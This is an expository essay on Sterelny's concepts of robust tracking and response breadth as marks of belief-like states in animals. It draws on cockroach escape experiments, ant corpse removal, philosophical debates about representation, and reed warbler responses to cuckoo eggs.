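# Robust tracking and response breadth: what separates belief-like states from simple cue-response control

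## What the two properties are and what they are meant to show

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny proposed robust tracking and response breadth as properties that distinguish an animal whose internal states work something like beliefs from one that merely reacts to a signal. An animal tracks a feature of its surroundings robustly when it registers the feature through several cues, so that it can still follow the feature if one cue fails. An internal state has response breadth when it can contribute to many different behaviours. Sterelny introduced both properties as part of a history of how minds evolved, but philosophers and psychologists can also look for them when they ask whether an animal believes anything.

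Human reflexes differ clearly from beliefs. The eye blinks when any object comes too close, and it makes the same movement for a fly as for a friend's finger. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) gives the example of a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. This belief is not tied to any particular movement. It may lead someone to the closet on a wet morning or help them work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and on a dry day it may not affect their behaviour at all.

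The contrast is harder to draw with animals, because they cannot say what they believe and a single piece of behaviour fits both descriptions. Suppose a small animal runs for its burrow as a hawk passes overhead. Perhaps it has registered that a hawk is near and, wanting safety, has taken the shortest way there. Or perhaps a moving shadow sets off running, and nothing inside the animal concerns hawks. An observer who sees one run cannot tell which description is right. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only across a range of cases, such as when the hawk comes without a shadow, a shadow comes without a hawk, or the burrow is too far off to reach. Robust tracking concerns how the animal responds as the cues change, and response breadth concerns how it responds as the rest of the situation changes.

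### Cues, states and beliefs

A cue is a physical signal at the sense organs, such as a gust of air or an odour, that an animal can register. Philosophers call the stimulation at the sense organs the proximal stimulus and the state of affairs in the environment the distal state. When a rabbit smells a fox upwind, the odour in its nostrils is the proximal stimulus and the fox's presence is the distal state. The need for robust tracking arises because the rabbit's survival depends on the fox, but only the odour reaches the rabbit.

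An internal state is any condition inside an animal, usually in its nervous system, that varies and affects what the animal does. Some internal states are representations, which means they stand for something and can be wrong about it. Millikan holds that any theory of representation must explain how such error is possible, and she explains it through biological function. Roughly, the function of a type of thing is whatever it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. A thing can have a function that it seldom performs. For example, the function of the eyeblink is to keep things out of the eye, even though it may do so only once in many blinks. Likewise, the mechanisms that produce a certain state in the presence of foxes may misfire and produce it when there is no fox, in which case the state misrepresents.

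This literature defines belief by its functional role, meaning how an internal state comes about and what it does in combination with other states, whether or not its owner can put it into words. A belief registers how things are, and it guides action only together with wants and other information. Someone who believes that the umbrella is in the closet but does not mind getting wet leaves it there. Wants are motivational states, which Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, also defines by their function, which is to produce some definite effect, such as food or warmth. "Belief-like state" is a cautious term for a state that plays roughly the role of belief, however much else it has in common with the beliefs of an adult human.

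### From detection systems to decoupled representation

Sterelny starts with a simple detection system, which links one specific environmental signal to one specific response, and builds on it. His example is a cockroach that runs from a gust of air. The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) uses the example of ants, which carry a corpse out of the nest when they detect the oleic acid it gives off as it decays. The ant's state cannot be divided into one part that registers the corpse and another that prompts its removal.

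Sterelny allows that detection systems can be inborn or produced by simple associative learning. Pure ones may be hard to find, and Spurrett (2015) remarks in *The Natural History of Desire* that some of Sterelny's own examples are animals more flexible than the definition permits. Spurrett keeps the notion as an idealisation, useful for thinking about the disadvantages of simple control and what it can achieve, even if no organism fits the definition exactly.

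How well a detection system serves an animal depends on how the cues it can detect match the things that matter to the animal. In what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, the match is simple and reliable, so the animal can act on a single cue. In a translucent environment the match is complex, and one important state of affairs may produce many different cues. An environment is hostile when other organisms cause the mismatch by deceiving or hiding. For example, some fireflies find mates by approaching their own species' flash sequence, and predators produce the same sequence to lure and eat them. These terms describe an animal's relation to its surroundings, so the same woodland could be transparent to an animal with a good sense of smell and translucent to one without.

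Robust tracking adds complexity to the input side. Spurrett describes it as linking a response to "multiple, integrated cues", and the integration matters as much as the number of cues. Suppose the burrowing animal had three separate triggers, so that a moving shadow, a hawk's call and a sudden silence among the songbirds could each make it run. It would have three detection systems that produce the same response. If the three cues instead affected a common internal state, a shadow would count for less while the songbirds were still singing, and on a dull day without shadows the animal could still detect the hawk by ear. That state would track the hawk, whereas each separate trigger tracked only one sign of it. Sterelny's own example is the reed warbler, which uses several kinds of evidence to decide whether to reject an egg.

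Response breadth is the elaboration on the output side. An animal that has registered a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on with heightened vigilance, and the choice may depend on the animal's own condition. Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, lists the labels for these distinctions in Sterelny's book: tracking is single-cued or multi-cued, and response breadth is narrow-banded or broad-banded.

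Decoupled representations are at the broad end. Sterelny defines them as internal states that track aspects of the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". The word "function" matters because a decoupled state does help to control behaviour whenever the animal acts on it. But it isn't for any one behaviour, in the way that the ant's state is for removing corpses. Sterelny calls true beliefs a "fuel for success", meaning that they are a store of information that helps the animal in many different actions.

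Sterelny also writes, in a passage that *Decoupled Representation* quotes, that decoupled representation evolves as response breadth increases and is "nothing but very broad-banded response". Taken literally, this makes decoupling depend only on output and come in degrees. Spurrett instead presents it as the result of combining robust tracking with response breadth. The two accounts are closer than they look, because Sterelny defines decoupling by response breadth but still expects robust tracking to accompany it. According to *Decoupled Representation*, he grants that tracking by a single cue could in principle yield a decoupled state, but he thinks this combination is unlikely to evolve, because a state that feeds into many actions needs to be reliable and a single cue is relatively unreliable.

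Other writers use "decoupled" to mean independent of the stimulus, which can cause confusion. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a popular way of distinguishing representations from mere causal links between stimulus and response. Under this approach, a representation must be able to explain what an animal does independently of any specific stimulus condition. The paper cites Sterelny among the philosophers who take this approach. Robust tracking does provide some independence from the stimulus, since no single cue is essential, but Sterelny's definition concerns decoupling from behaviour.

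### The four combinations

An animal can use few or many cues and, independently, have few or many responses, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates each with an imaginary version of the burrowing animal. The distal state in every cell is a nearby hawk.

| | One response | Many responses |
|---|---|---|
| One cue | The animal registers the hawk only by a moving shadow, and it always runs for its burrow. This is a detection system. | The animal registers the hawk only by a moving shadow. It runs if the burrow is close, freezes if the grass is long, and stands its ground if it has young. This is response breadth without robust tracking. |
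| Many cues | The animal weighs shadow, call and the silence of other birds together, and it always runs for its burrow. This is robust tracking without response breadth. | The animal weighs the same cues together. It runs, freezes or stands its ground as the situation requires, and later in the day it takes a longer path to avoid the clearing. This is both properties at once and, if the breadth is great enough, a decoupled representation. |

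The animal at the top right would mistake a child's kite for a hawk and choose a response that would suit a real one. The animal at the bottom left would be much harder to fool, but it has only one response to what it detects. Both properties come in degrees, so real animals may fall near a line between cells.

One animal can also occupy several cells, since the table sorts internal states and not whole creatures. A person, for example, has both an eyeblink response and beliefs about umbrellas. For the same reason, response breadth differs from the size of an animal's repertoire. One animal might have fifty detection systems that each lead to a single behaviour, such as running from gusts of air, eating whatever smells of sugar, or digging when the soil is damp. Whatever it registers for digging is useless to it for feeding. Another animal might have only five behaviours but a single state,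 set up by the presence of a hawk, that could contribute to all five. Only the second animal has a state with response breadth. A researcher who wants to demonstrate response breadth therefore has to show that the same state lies behind the different responses, not just that the responses differ.

"Robust tracking" is also ambiguous. The abstract to an online draft of Spurrett (2015) describes it as sensitivity to "a wider range of environmental states, including distal ones", and the published abstract keeps a shorter version of that phrase. The body of the paper gives Sterelny's meaning, which is the use of many cues to track one feature. These are different properties, because an animal with only one cue each for hawks, foxes, rain and ripe fruit would be sensitive to a fair range of environmental states without tracking any of them robustly in Sterelny's sense.

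Mentioning distal states also does little to separate simple control from anything more belief-like. Millikan (2001), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, argues that even the most primitive representations are mostly of distal affairs. If she is right, a state like the ant's may already concern the corpse rather than the acid, even though the ant relies on a single chemical. From here on, robust tracking therefore means registering one feature through many cues.

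### Where the scheme comes from and what it is for

One of two earlier ideas behind the scheme is the environmental complexity thesis, which Godfrey-Smith (1996) states in *Naturalism and teleology*: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." Complexity here means that an animal's surroundings vary across places and times in ways that bear on what it should do. Sterelny says more about which complexity matters, and he looks for it in the relation between the cues an animal can detect and the states of the world it needs to respond to.

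The other idea is Millikan's. She begins with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If someone uses the list for shopping and the bag doesn't match it, the mistake is in the bag. If someone uses it as an inventory of the bag, a mismatch is a mistake in the list. Millikan calls a representation directive when it shows what is to be done, like the shopping list, and descriptive when it shows what is the case, like the inventory. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive. She proposes that some representations are both at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, a name taken from Doctor Dolittle.

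Her simplest example is a hen's food call, which amounts to both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat". The chicks go straight to the place, without first inferring where to walk from a belief about where the food is and a desire to eat. Millikan insists that such a representation is more primitive than a description joined to a command. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, which takes some practical inference. A pushmi-pullyu representation doesn't require that inference. As Spurrett notes, Sterelny's detection systems work in this way, because each ties what it registers to what it triggers. A decoupled representation describes a situation without also commanding a response.

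Sterelny wanted the scheme to bear on a dispute about folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Jerry Fodor and others hold that this practice succeeds because it contains a largely true theory of how minds work. Paul and Patricia Churchland hold that it describes the mind very badly. Sterelny's position lies between theirs and rests on what he calls the minimal commitment of folk psychology. As Stich quotes it, the commitment is that people form and use both decoupled representations and representations of the targets of their actions. If human minds contained nothing corresponding to beliefs and preferences, everyday explanation would be wrong about even the broad structure of thought. Sterelny thinks that human minds do contain decoupled representations, and he tries to make their existence intelligible by explaining how they could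 have developed from detection systems. On Spurrett's reading, he leaves it unclear how widely belief-like states occur in other species but regards some other primates as plausible cases.

Robust tracking and response breadth concern only the belief half of folk psychology. In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sterelny (2001) objected to the tacit assumption that belief and preference evolved together. He argued that an organism could have belief-like representations of its world but be motivated by a fairly simple hierarchy of drives. Evidence that an animal has belief-like states therefore does not show how its motivation is organised.

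## The cockroach's escape run: one cue, one response

The American cockroach, *Periplaneta americana*, often gets away when a toad strikes at it. Sterelny uses this escape, in which the insect registers a gust of air and runs, as his example of a detection system. Biologists had studied the escape in detail long before he wrote, so the evidence is detailed enough to check how closely the cockroach fits the definition.

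### From the strike to the run

A toad that lunges at a cockroach pushes air ahead of it, and the air reaches the cockroach before the toad's tongue does. The cockroach detects this air with about 440 fine hairs on the undersides of its cerci, a pair of appendages at the rear of the abdomen. Spurrett's summary of Sterelny's example mistakenly puts the hairs on the head. When air bends the hairs, their sensory cells excite the giant interneurons, seven pairs of unusually thick nerve cells that carry the signal forward to the nerve centres controlling the legs. Most of these interneurons respond more strongly to wind from some directions than from others, so their activity indicates the wind's direction.

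Camhi and Tom (1978), in *The Escape Behavior of the Cockroach Periplaneta americana*, filmed cockroaches while blowing controlled puffs of wind at them. The insects began to move about 58 milliseconds after the wind arrived. They first pivoted about a point near the rear of the body, which swung the head away from the wind, and then ran in more varied directions. The legs were making the right movements for the turn within the first 16 milliseconds of movement. That is presumably too early for the cockroach to have sensed and corrected its own turn, so Camhi and Tom suggest that the turn may run without feedback once it has started.

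Camhi and Tom also put glue on the cerci. Cockroaches with glue on the undersides, where the wind-sensitive hairs are, ignored every puff, even from the front. Glue on the upper surfaces, which lack these hairs, made little difference. When they twisted both cerci clockwise and fixed them in place with wax, the insects' turns shifted by about 65 degrees, as if the wind had come from a different direction. The cockroach therefore takes the direction of the wind from the hairs alone.

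A second paper under the same title, by Camhi, Tom and Volman (1978), replaced the puffs with toads. The experimenters put wax on the cerci of some cockroaches and on the belly plates of others, to control for the effect of the wax itself. Untreated cockroaches escaped 24 of 44 strikes (55%) and those with waxed bellies escaped 17 of 36 (47%), but those with waxed cerci escaped only 2 of 24 (8%). A single cockroach made both of those escapes, and some of its wax may have come off.

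Camhi and colleagues then measured the toad's wind by pulling an anaesthetised cockroach on a thread past a toad and recording the air speed beside the cockroach. On average, cockroaches that escaped had begun to move 17 milliseconds before the tongue appeared. The wind could have triggered the escape no later than 58 milliseconds before that movement, when the air was moving at about 22 millimetres per second. Restrained cockroaches responded to much slower air, with an average threshold of about 3 millimetres per second, although measurement errors at such low speeds mean the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 5.

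Air at the threshold speed arrived when the toad was still about 10 centimetres away. The cockroaches then took about 120 milliseconds to move, roughly twice as long as with the puffs. Camhi and colleagues suggest that the toad's weaker wind may have slowed the response, but they had no direct evidence for this. The tongue reached the cockroach's original position about 33 milliseconds after the insect started to move. By then the insect had done little except pivot, so the pivot had saved it rather than the run. In most of the escapes that could be analysed, a further delay of one or two film frames (16 milliseconds each) would have let the tongue hit the insect.

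### Whether wind is the only cue

The toad experiments provide good evidence that sight, sound and smell play little part in triggering the run. Cockroaches often walked over motionless toads and even rested on them. Sharp taps on the chamber, much louder than a striking toad, did not make them run. Toads also struck at cockroaches from behind a transparent barrier, which let the insects see the attack but blocked the wind. In dim light, none of the 52 strikes produced a response. In brighter light, 3 of 33 strikes were followed by runs that sight might have triggered.

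However, the effective cue is narrower than "a gust of air". Currents in the laboratory often moved several times faster than the threshold speed without disturbing the cockroaches. They accelerated much more slowly than the puffs, and Camhi and colleagues suggested that the insects detect this difference. The later study *Discrimination of sensory signals from noise in the escape system* supports this explanation. Its recordings show that the three largest giant interneurons fire more when the air accelerates faster, and that a toad's strike accelerates the air enough, and early enough, to account for the escape. A cockroach can thus rule out many false alarms using wind alone.

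Touch is a bigger problem for the claim that the cockroach uses one cue. In most toad strikes, the cockroach began to move while the toad was still beyond the reach of its antennae, so touch could not have contributed. Comer, Mara and colleagues (1994), in *Multisenory control of escape in the cockroach Periplaneta americana*, recorded encounters with four kinds of predator. Spiders struck from closer range and usually touched the cockroach, often on an antenna, before it began to escape. Removing the antennae significantly reduced the cockroaches' success against spiders, but removing the cerci did not. In controlled tests, an abrupt touch on the antennae, legs or body produced a quick turn away followed by a run, much as wind does.

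The cockroach therefore escapes in response to at least two kinds of cue, wind and touch. It would track predators robustly if both cues affected a common state that registered a predator nearby, but they might instead be separate triggers for similar movements. The evidence from Comer and colleagues favours separate triggers, since cutting nerve pathways showed that escape from touch does not depend on the giant interneurons. The two pathways must come together somewhere, because they move the same legs, but they could do so without a state that keeps track of predators. It would be better evidence of such a state if one cue changed how the cockroach responded to the other, for example if the touch of a harmless object made it less ready to run from a puff of air.

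Comer and Baba (2011), in *Active touch in orthopteroid insects*, a review of cockroaches, crickets and their relatives, report that contact with a predator may lead to escape, while contact with a member of the same species usually does not. The insect must therefore get some information about what touched it, even if the only outcomes are escape or no escape.

### Whether the run is one response

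A cockroach running away from the same cue can take different directions on different runs. In *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories*, Domenici, Booth and colleagues (2008) used wind to startle five cockroaches 75 to 93 times each. They measured the direction of each escape relative to the wind, where 180 degrees means directly away from it. The escapes clustered at about 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees, clearly in four of the insects and less so in the fifth. Another 86 cockroaches, each startled only once, showed much the same pattern, so the clusters are not just the habits of a few individuals.

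The cockroaches made whatever turn would bring them onto one of the preferred directions. Their turns varied smoothly in size, so a mechanical limit on how far a cockroach can turn would not explain this pattern. Domenici and colleagues also found several clusters when they reanalysed earlier data, including Camhi and Tom's, but at different angles. The existence of preferred directions is therefore better established than their exact values. Domenici and colleagues think the variety keeps a predator from learning where its prey will go. A more recent study, *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, instead derives several preferred directions from how the prey turns and where the predator's attack ends.

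On either explanation, having several escape directions is not response breadth, which would require information other than the wind cue to affect the choice. Wind direction does affect which of the preferred directions a cockroach uses, but it is part of the same cue. The remaining variation would make a cockroach harder to catch even if the choice were random, and a random choice does not use other information.

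A flying cockroach comes closer to having a second response. Ganihar, Libersat and colleagues report in *Wind-evoked evasive responses in flying cockroaches* that the ventral giant interneurons, which start the turn and run in a standing insect, are silent during flight because other nerve cells strongly inhibit them. The dorsal giant interneurons respond strongly to wind instead. The effect of wind therefore depends on whether the cockroach is flying. But the insect is switching between pathways, not using one state in two ways, so this also falls short of response breadth.

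The cockroach gives some support to Spurrett's doubt that pure detection systems exist. It filters wind by acceleration, also escapes from touch, and uses different pathways when it flies. But it has no known use for what it registers except escape, so the wind-triggered turn is still about as close to Sterelny's definition as any well-studied behaviour is likely to come.

### How a single cue can mislead

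An animal that relies on a single cue will act wrongly whenever the cue appears without the thing it normally indicates. Wilson, Durlach and Roth showed this in 1958 with oleic acid, which ant corpses give off. When they put the acid on a live ant, its nestmates treated it as a corpse and carried it out of the nest, even though its struggling showed it was alive. *Flexible Content* (2005), a blog post on what flexible behaviour reveals about the contents of minds, describes how Sterelny used the result in an earlier paper, "Basic Minds".

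Other animals can exploit the same weakness. Some predators lure fireflies by copying their mating flashes. The fireflies respond to the cue as they should, but it leads them to a predator instead of a mate. Spurrett also cites Sterelny's example of beetles that live as parasites in ants' nests. Ants recognise invaders by their lack of the colony's chemical signals, and attack them. The beetles copy those signals and the gestures ants use to get food from one another, so the colony tolerates and feeds them. Relying on one cue may still be best for an animal if such mistakes are rare or do little harm.

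But stories about insects can exaggerate how rigid they are. In the best-known one, a digger wasp (*Sphex*) brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, and then drags it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often said that she will repeat this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. In *The Sphex Story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and found that the observations had been mixed from the beginning. Some of Fabre's wasps gave up the routine after a few repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

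The ant experiment shows that the acid can outweigh an ant's struggles, but it doesn't show that the acid alone determines how ants treat the dead. Artiga reports in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that Choe and colleagues (2009) found the compounds that prompt removal on living ants as well as dead ones. Living ants also give off chemical "vital signs" that stop their nestmates from responding to those compounds. Choe and colleagues studied Argentine ants. If the same were true of the ants in the 1958 experiment, the treated ants' vital signs should have kept them from being removed, so perhaps the species differ or a large enough dose of acid overrides the vital signs.

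The Argentine ant's tracking is not robust either, even though it uses two chemical cues. The ant needs both the corpse compound and the absence of vital signs to identify a corpse correctly. If a living ant failed to produce the vital signs, its nestmates would carry it out, because the other cue does not compensate for the failure.

### Whether a detector represents anything

The ants can mistake a live nestmate for a corpse only if something inside them represents a corpse, and philosophers disagree about whether a state tied to one cue and one response represents anything. *Flexible Content* reports that Sterelny, in "Basic Minds", made robust tracking a necessary condition for genuine representation. On that view, the ants react to the acid but have no internal state that stands for death or corpses.

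The post also describes Colin Allen and Marc Hauser's test for a concept of death, which is whether an animal can revise what it counts as evidence of death. After oleic acid had misled it a few times, an animal with the concept should check for other signs before removing a nestmate. *Flexible Content* argues that an animal which could never tell death apart from oleic acid has no concept of death. It also argues that crediting the ants with a belief that the nestmate is dead adds nothing to the explanation, though one could always do so by saying they are bad at noticing evidence to the contrary. The claim about concepts seems right, but a state might represent something without being a concept of it.

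The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more general reason to doubt that information controls rigid behaviour. Suppose predators have evolved to avoid brightly coloured prey because bright prey are usually poisonous. The predators then become isolated in a place where all the bright prey are harmless mimics. Bright colour no longer carries the information that prey is poisonous, but the predators still avoid it. Dretske concluded that the information had not been controlling the behaviour. He thought learned behaviour was different, because an animal that had learned to avoid the colour would usually stop once avoiding it no longer brought any benefit.

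William Ramsey went further and compared such states to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement is a reliable sign that someone has pulled the trigger, but the pin does its job by striking the cartridge, and being a sign plays no part in that. Perhaps the cockroach's giant interneurons likewise serve only as a link in a causal chain.

In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Todd Ganson replies to both of them by shifting what needs explaining from the behaviour to its success. He grants that the isolated predators behave as before, but points out that their behaviour no longer succeeds, because they now turn down good food. The information was relevant to whether avoidance helped the predator, even if it was not needed to produce avoidance on each occasion. Ganson therefore proposes changing how well the cue indicates what matters, while leaving the causal path from cue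 to response alone, and testing whether the behaviour still succeeds.

Animal reflexes often pass this test, although the firing pin fails it. Some molluscs snap shut when a shadow falls on them. In a place without predators, they would still close in response to shadows, but every closure would be a false alarm. The cockroach would pass as well. In a room where a machine made toad-like puffs of air all day, it would turn and run as efficiently as ever but gain nothing, because the air is harmless and worth responding to only as a sign of something else.

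Ganson's test is less useful for reflexes whose stimulus is what matters. The pupil narrows in bright light, and the amount of light at the eye is what it needs to match, so there is no further correlation to disrupt. Ganson still counts the signal as carrying information, because this gives biologists one account of all such reflexes. A critic could accept the account of the molluscs without extending it to the pupil. Plants that time their flowering by the length of the night also pass the test, since florists can use lamps to make them flower out of season. Ganson welcomes this result, but it means that passing the test is not a sign of anything like a mind.

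Artiga goes further than Ganson and claims that many detectors are full-blown representations, not marginal ones. His main example is a cricket that bats hunt. About a quarter of its 60 to 70 hearing cells respond best to high frequencies, including a bat's ultrasound. These cells excite a nerve cell called AN2, whose firing makes the cricket steer away. Artiga argues that AN2's firing represents a bat because it meets three conditions people normally expect of a representation: its content helps explain behaviour, suggests useful research questions, and can be false, as when the cell fires and there is no bat.

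Artiga also points out that Dretske's example does not show that information matters in learned behaviour but not in inherited behaviour. Dretske imagined a change too recent for natural selection to have acted on it. An animal that had learned to avoid bats would also keep behaving as before if the change were too recent for any further learning.

Nicholas Shea instead requires a representational system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and across a range of conditions, which is close to requiring robust tracking. Artiga replies that such a system would succeed more often, but that even a system without this robustness succeeds because its inner states correlate with bats or corpses. Artiga holds that this correlation is enough to make the content of those states explanatory.

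The most difficult objection for Artiga is that saying AN2 represents a bat adds nothing to an explanation that doesn't mention content. Ultrasound makes AN2 fire, AN2 makes the cricket turn, and evolution preserved the arrangement because ultrasound usually came from bats. Artiga replies that, if the leading naturalistic theories of content are right, having such functions and correlations is the same thing as having content, so the objector has described a representation in other words. That may be so, but the reply relies on those theories, and he had set out to defend the view that detectors represent while relying on them as little as possible.

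If Ganson and Artiga are right, the cockroach's state may represent a predator, and may do so falsely when an experimenter makes the wind. But the state still has only one use, so it is not decoupled in the sense of Sterelny's 2003 book. Their view would count against Sterelny's earlier claim that the ant represents nothing at all, but not against the distinction between a detection system and a belief-like state.

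### Triggers and continuous control

Kathleen Akins and Pollon object to the starting point itself. Walmsley (2022) reports their argument, from a paper then in preparation, in a thesis that defends Sterelny against them and against Wayne Christensen, who thinks complex control evolved much earlier than Sterelny allows. Akins and Pollon argue that detection systems cannot explain a great deal of the most basic behaviour, because much of it requires ongoing coordination and it can be hard to say where the input ends and the output begins. In walking, for example, each step changes the pressure on the feet and the position of the body, and these changes affect the next step, so there is no separate signal that sets off a response and then ends.

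The objection also matters for robust tracking and response breadth. If an animal's control of its movements has no identifiable point between input and output, it is unclear which state to examine for either property.

Walmsley accepts that control often involves ongoing coordination and that Sterelny's account draws the boundary between input and output too sharply. He also accepts that Sterelny gives few details of how simple control shades into complex control. But he argues that the account needs no major revision, and he builds ongoing coordination into it. Whether this saves Sterelny's account or replaces part of it depends on how much of basic behaviour the original detection system was meant to cover. The detection system is a poor general model of how simple animals move about, but a better model of the first moments of an emergency.

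The opening pivot of the cockroach's escape is over so quickly that it may well run without feedback, and the wind can be described separately from the turn it causes. The run that follows is less predictable. In half of the larger turns that Camhi and Tom filmed, the insect reversed direction by at least 10 degrees within a quarter of a second. A trigger explains why the cockroach started to move when it did, but a full explanation of where it ended up would probably have to include what it sensed along the way.

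## The reed warbler and the cuckoo's egg: many cues, one decision

Common cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of smaller birds, and in the marshes of England one of their main hosts is the reed warbler, *Acrocephalus scirpaceus*. The warbler is Sterelny's example of robust tracking because it uses several kinds of evidence to detect a cuckoo's egg. Spurrett lists the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest.

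Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes how cuckoos parasitize reed warblers. A female cuckoo comes to the nest in the late afternoon, during the warblers' laying period. In less than ten seconds, she removes one of their eggs, lays her own in its place and leaves. Her chick hatches before the others and, when only a few hours old, pushes everything else out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves.

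A pair that keeps a cuckoo's egg therefore loses its whole brood. However, the cuckoos that specialise on reed warblers lay eggs that look much like the warblers' own, and a pair that is too ready to reject eggs will sometimes throw out the wrong one. Only about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain contain a cuckoo's egg. The warbler's environment is thus hostile in Sterelny's sense.

### Experiments with model eggs

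Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke began putting model eggs into warblers' nests in 1985, at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) gives the counts for these tests and for later ones at the same site. The models were resin eggs the size and weight of a real cuckoo's. Some had the speckled green pattern of eggs laid by cuckoos that use reed warblers as hosts. Others copied the eggs of cuckoos that use different hosts, and were either plain blue or pale grey with brown spots. The experimenters added one model to each nest, usually on the day the warblers laid their fourth egg. They counted the model as rejected if it disappeared or the birds deserted the clutch, and as accepted if the birds were still incubating it six days after the clutch was complete.

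In 1985 and 1986 the warblers rejected 31 of the 42 eggs that did not match their own (74%), but only 1 of the 25 that did (4%). At some other nests, the experimenters displayed a stuffed adult cuckoo for five minutes before they added a matching egg. The warblers then rejected 9 of 23 (39%). Davies gives a higher rejection rate, 56%, after the warblers saw a stuffed cuckoo. On either figure, many warblers that had seen the cuckoo rejected matching eggs, which they would otherwise almost always have kept.

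Timing mattered too. The warblers rejected every matching egg that appeared before they had started their own clutch. They were also more likely to reject a matching egg that arrived at dawn, when warblers lay, than one that arrived in the afternoon. The number of eggs made no difference, since the warblers responded the same way whether the experimenters replaced one of their eggs with the model or added the model to the clutch.

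A related species seems to use timing differently. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) tested the birds' responses to eggs at three stages of breeding. The warblers rejected every non-matching egg before they began to lay, and 87% of them once they had several eggs of their own. But they accepted all the closely matching eggs, even in an empty nest, where an egg could not have been theirs. The matching eggs were real eggs from other Oriental reed warblers, which may be harder for a bird to tell from its own than painted resin eggs, so the difference between the species could come from the eggs and not the birds.

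The reed warblers' response to the same model eggs also changed over the years. As cuckoos became scarce at Wicken Fen, the share of nests with a cuckoo's egg fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. The warblers rejected 32 of 126 non-matching eggs in 1997 (25%) and 11 of 59 in 2012 (19%). By 1997, seeing a cuckoo no longer made a detectable difference to whether they rejected matching eggs. They rejected 5 of 30 after seeing one and 6 of 39 otherwise. Davies thinks the decline in rejection up to 1997 was too fast for genetic change, which suggests that individual warblers adjust to how many cuckoos are about.

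### Sightings and neighbours' alarms

Warblers can learn about local cuckoos from other warblers. A reed warbler that finds a cuckoo near its nest often mobs it, approaching closely while snapping its bill and giving rasping calls. Birds from the next territory come to watch. Davies and Welbergen, in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, found that warblers that had watched their neighbours mob a cuckoo were readier to mob cuckoos at their own nests, but no readier to mob parrots, which are harmless. Watching neighbours mob a parrot had no effect on their response to either bird.

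An experiment in 2013 and 2014, when real cuckoos were using only about 5% of nests, tested whether neighbours' alarms also affect whether warblers reject eggs. Each of 82 pairs encountered one model bird at its own nest and another on a neighbouring territory, where a loudspeaker played mobbing calls to attract the pair. Each model was either a cuckoo or a parrot, which gave four combinations. The experimenters then drew forty brown spots on one of the pair's own eggs. The warblers rejected an egg at 14 nests, and rejection rose only among pairs that had encountered a model cuckoo in both places.

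A second experiment, with 32 pairs, tested whether those pairs rejected more eggs just because they had encountered two cuckoos. Some pairs saw a cuckoo twice at their own nest, and others saw one there and one on a neighbour's territory. The second group still rejected more eggs.

These results are better evidence of integration than the 1980s tests with the stuffed cuckoo. The earlier results could be explained by two separate triggers whose effects added up, with a strange egg causing some rejections and the sight of a cuckoo causing others. But in the later experiment, neither a cuckoo at the nest nor a neighbour's alarm had a detectable effect by itself, so one kind of information must have changed the effect of the other. The number of rejections was small, though, and the experiments would be worth repeating with more pairs.

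It is less certain whether seeing a real cuckoo has the same effect as seeing a model. Štětková, Šulc and colleagues, in *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, filmed 70 nests of great reed warblers, a larger relative of the reed warbler, in the Czech Republic. They point out that earlier experimenters often left a motionless cuckoo at the nest for five minutes, whereas a real one usually stays for seconds. Great reed warblers that had seen a cuckoo laying in their nest rejected her egg in 20 of 49 cases (41%), and those that had not seen one did so in 6 of 21 (29%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The warblers were significantly more likely to reject eggs whose background colour differed more from that of their own, but differences in spotting and volume had no clear effect.

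With so few nests, the results are compatible with anything from a moderate negative effect of seeing a cuckoo to a large positive one. Cuckoos also used 76.5% of the nests in that area, so a warbler there has good reason to suspect an egg whether or not it has seen a cuckoo, and a sighting might add little. The study is a good reason not to rely too much on stuffed cuckoos, but it doesn't show that reed warblers at Wicken Fen ignore real ones.

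### How weak cues add up

A made-up example shows why several weak cues together can be more informative than any one of them. Suppose that 5% of nests contain a cuckoo's egg, and that a pair of warblers notices that one egg looks slightly odd, that a cuckoo has been at the nest, and that the neighbours are giving alarm calls. Each of these cues is twice as likely when the nest contains a cuckoo's egg as when it doesn't, so each has what statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 2.

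A 5% chance equals odds of 1 to 19. Each cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so they become 2 to 19 after the first cue, 4 to 19 after the second and 8 to 19 after the third. The table gives these odds as probabilities and repeats the calculation for a place where 10% of nests contain a cuckoo's egg.

| Cues noticed | Starting from 5% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
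| One | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Two | 17.4% | 30.8% |
| Three | 29.6% | 47.1% |

Even after three cues, it is more likely than not that the nest has no cuckoo's egg. But Davies and his colleagues calculated that, allowing for the eggs warblers lose through mistakes, rejecting a well-matched egg pays once the chance of a cuckoo's egg exceeds about 19%. If that chance starts at 5%, the pair passes the threshold only with the third cue, but if it starts at 10%, two cues are enough.

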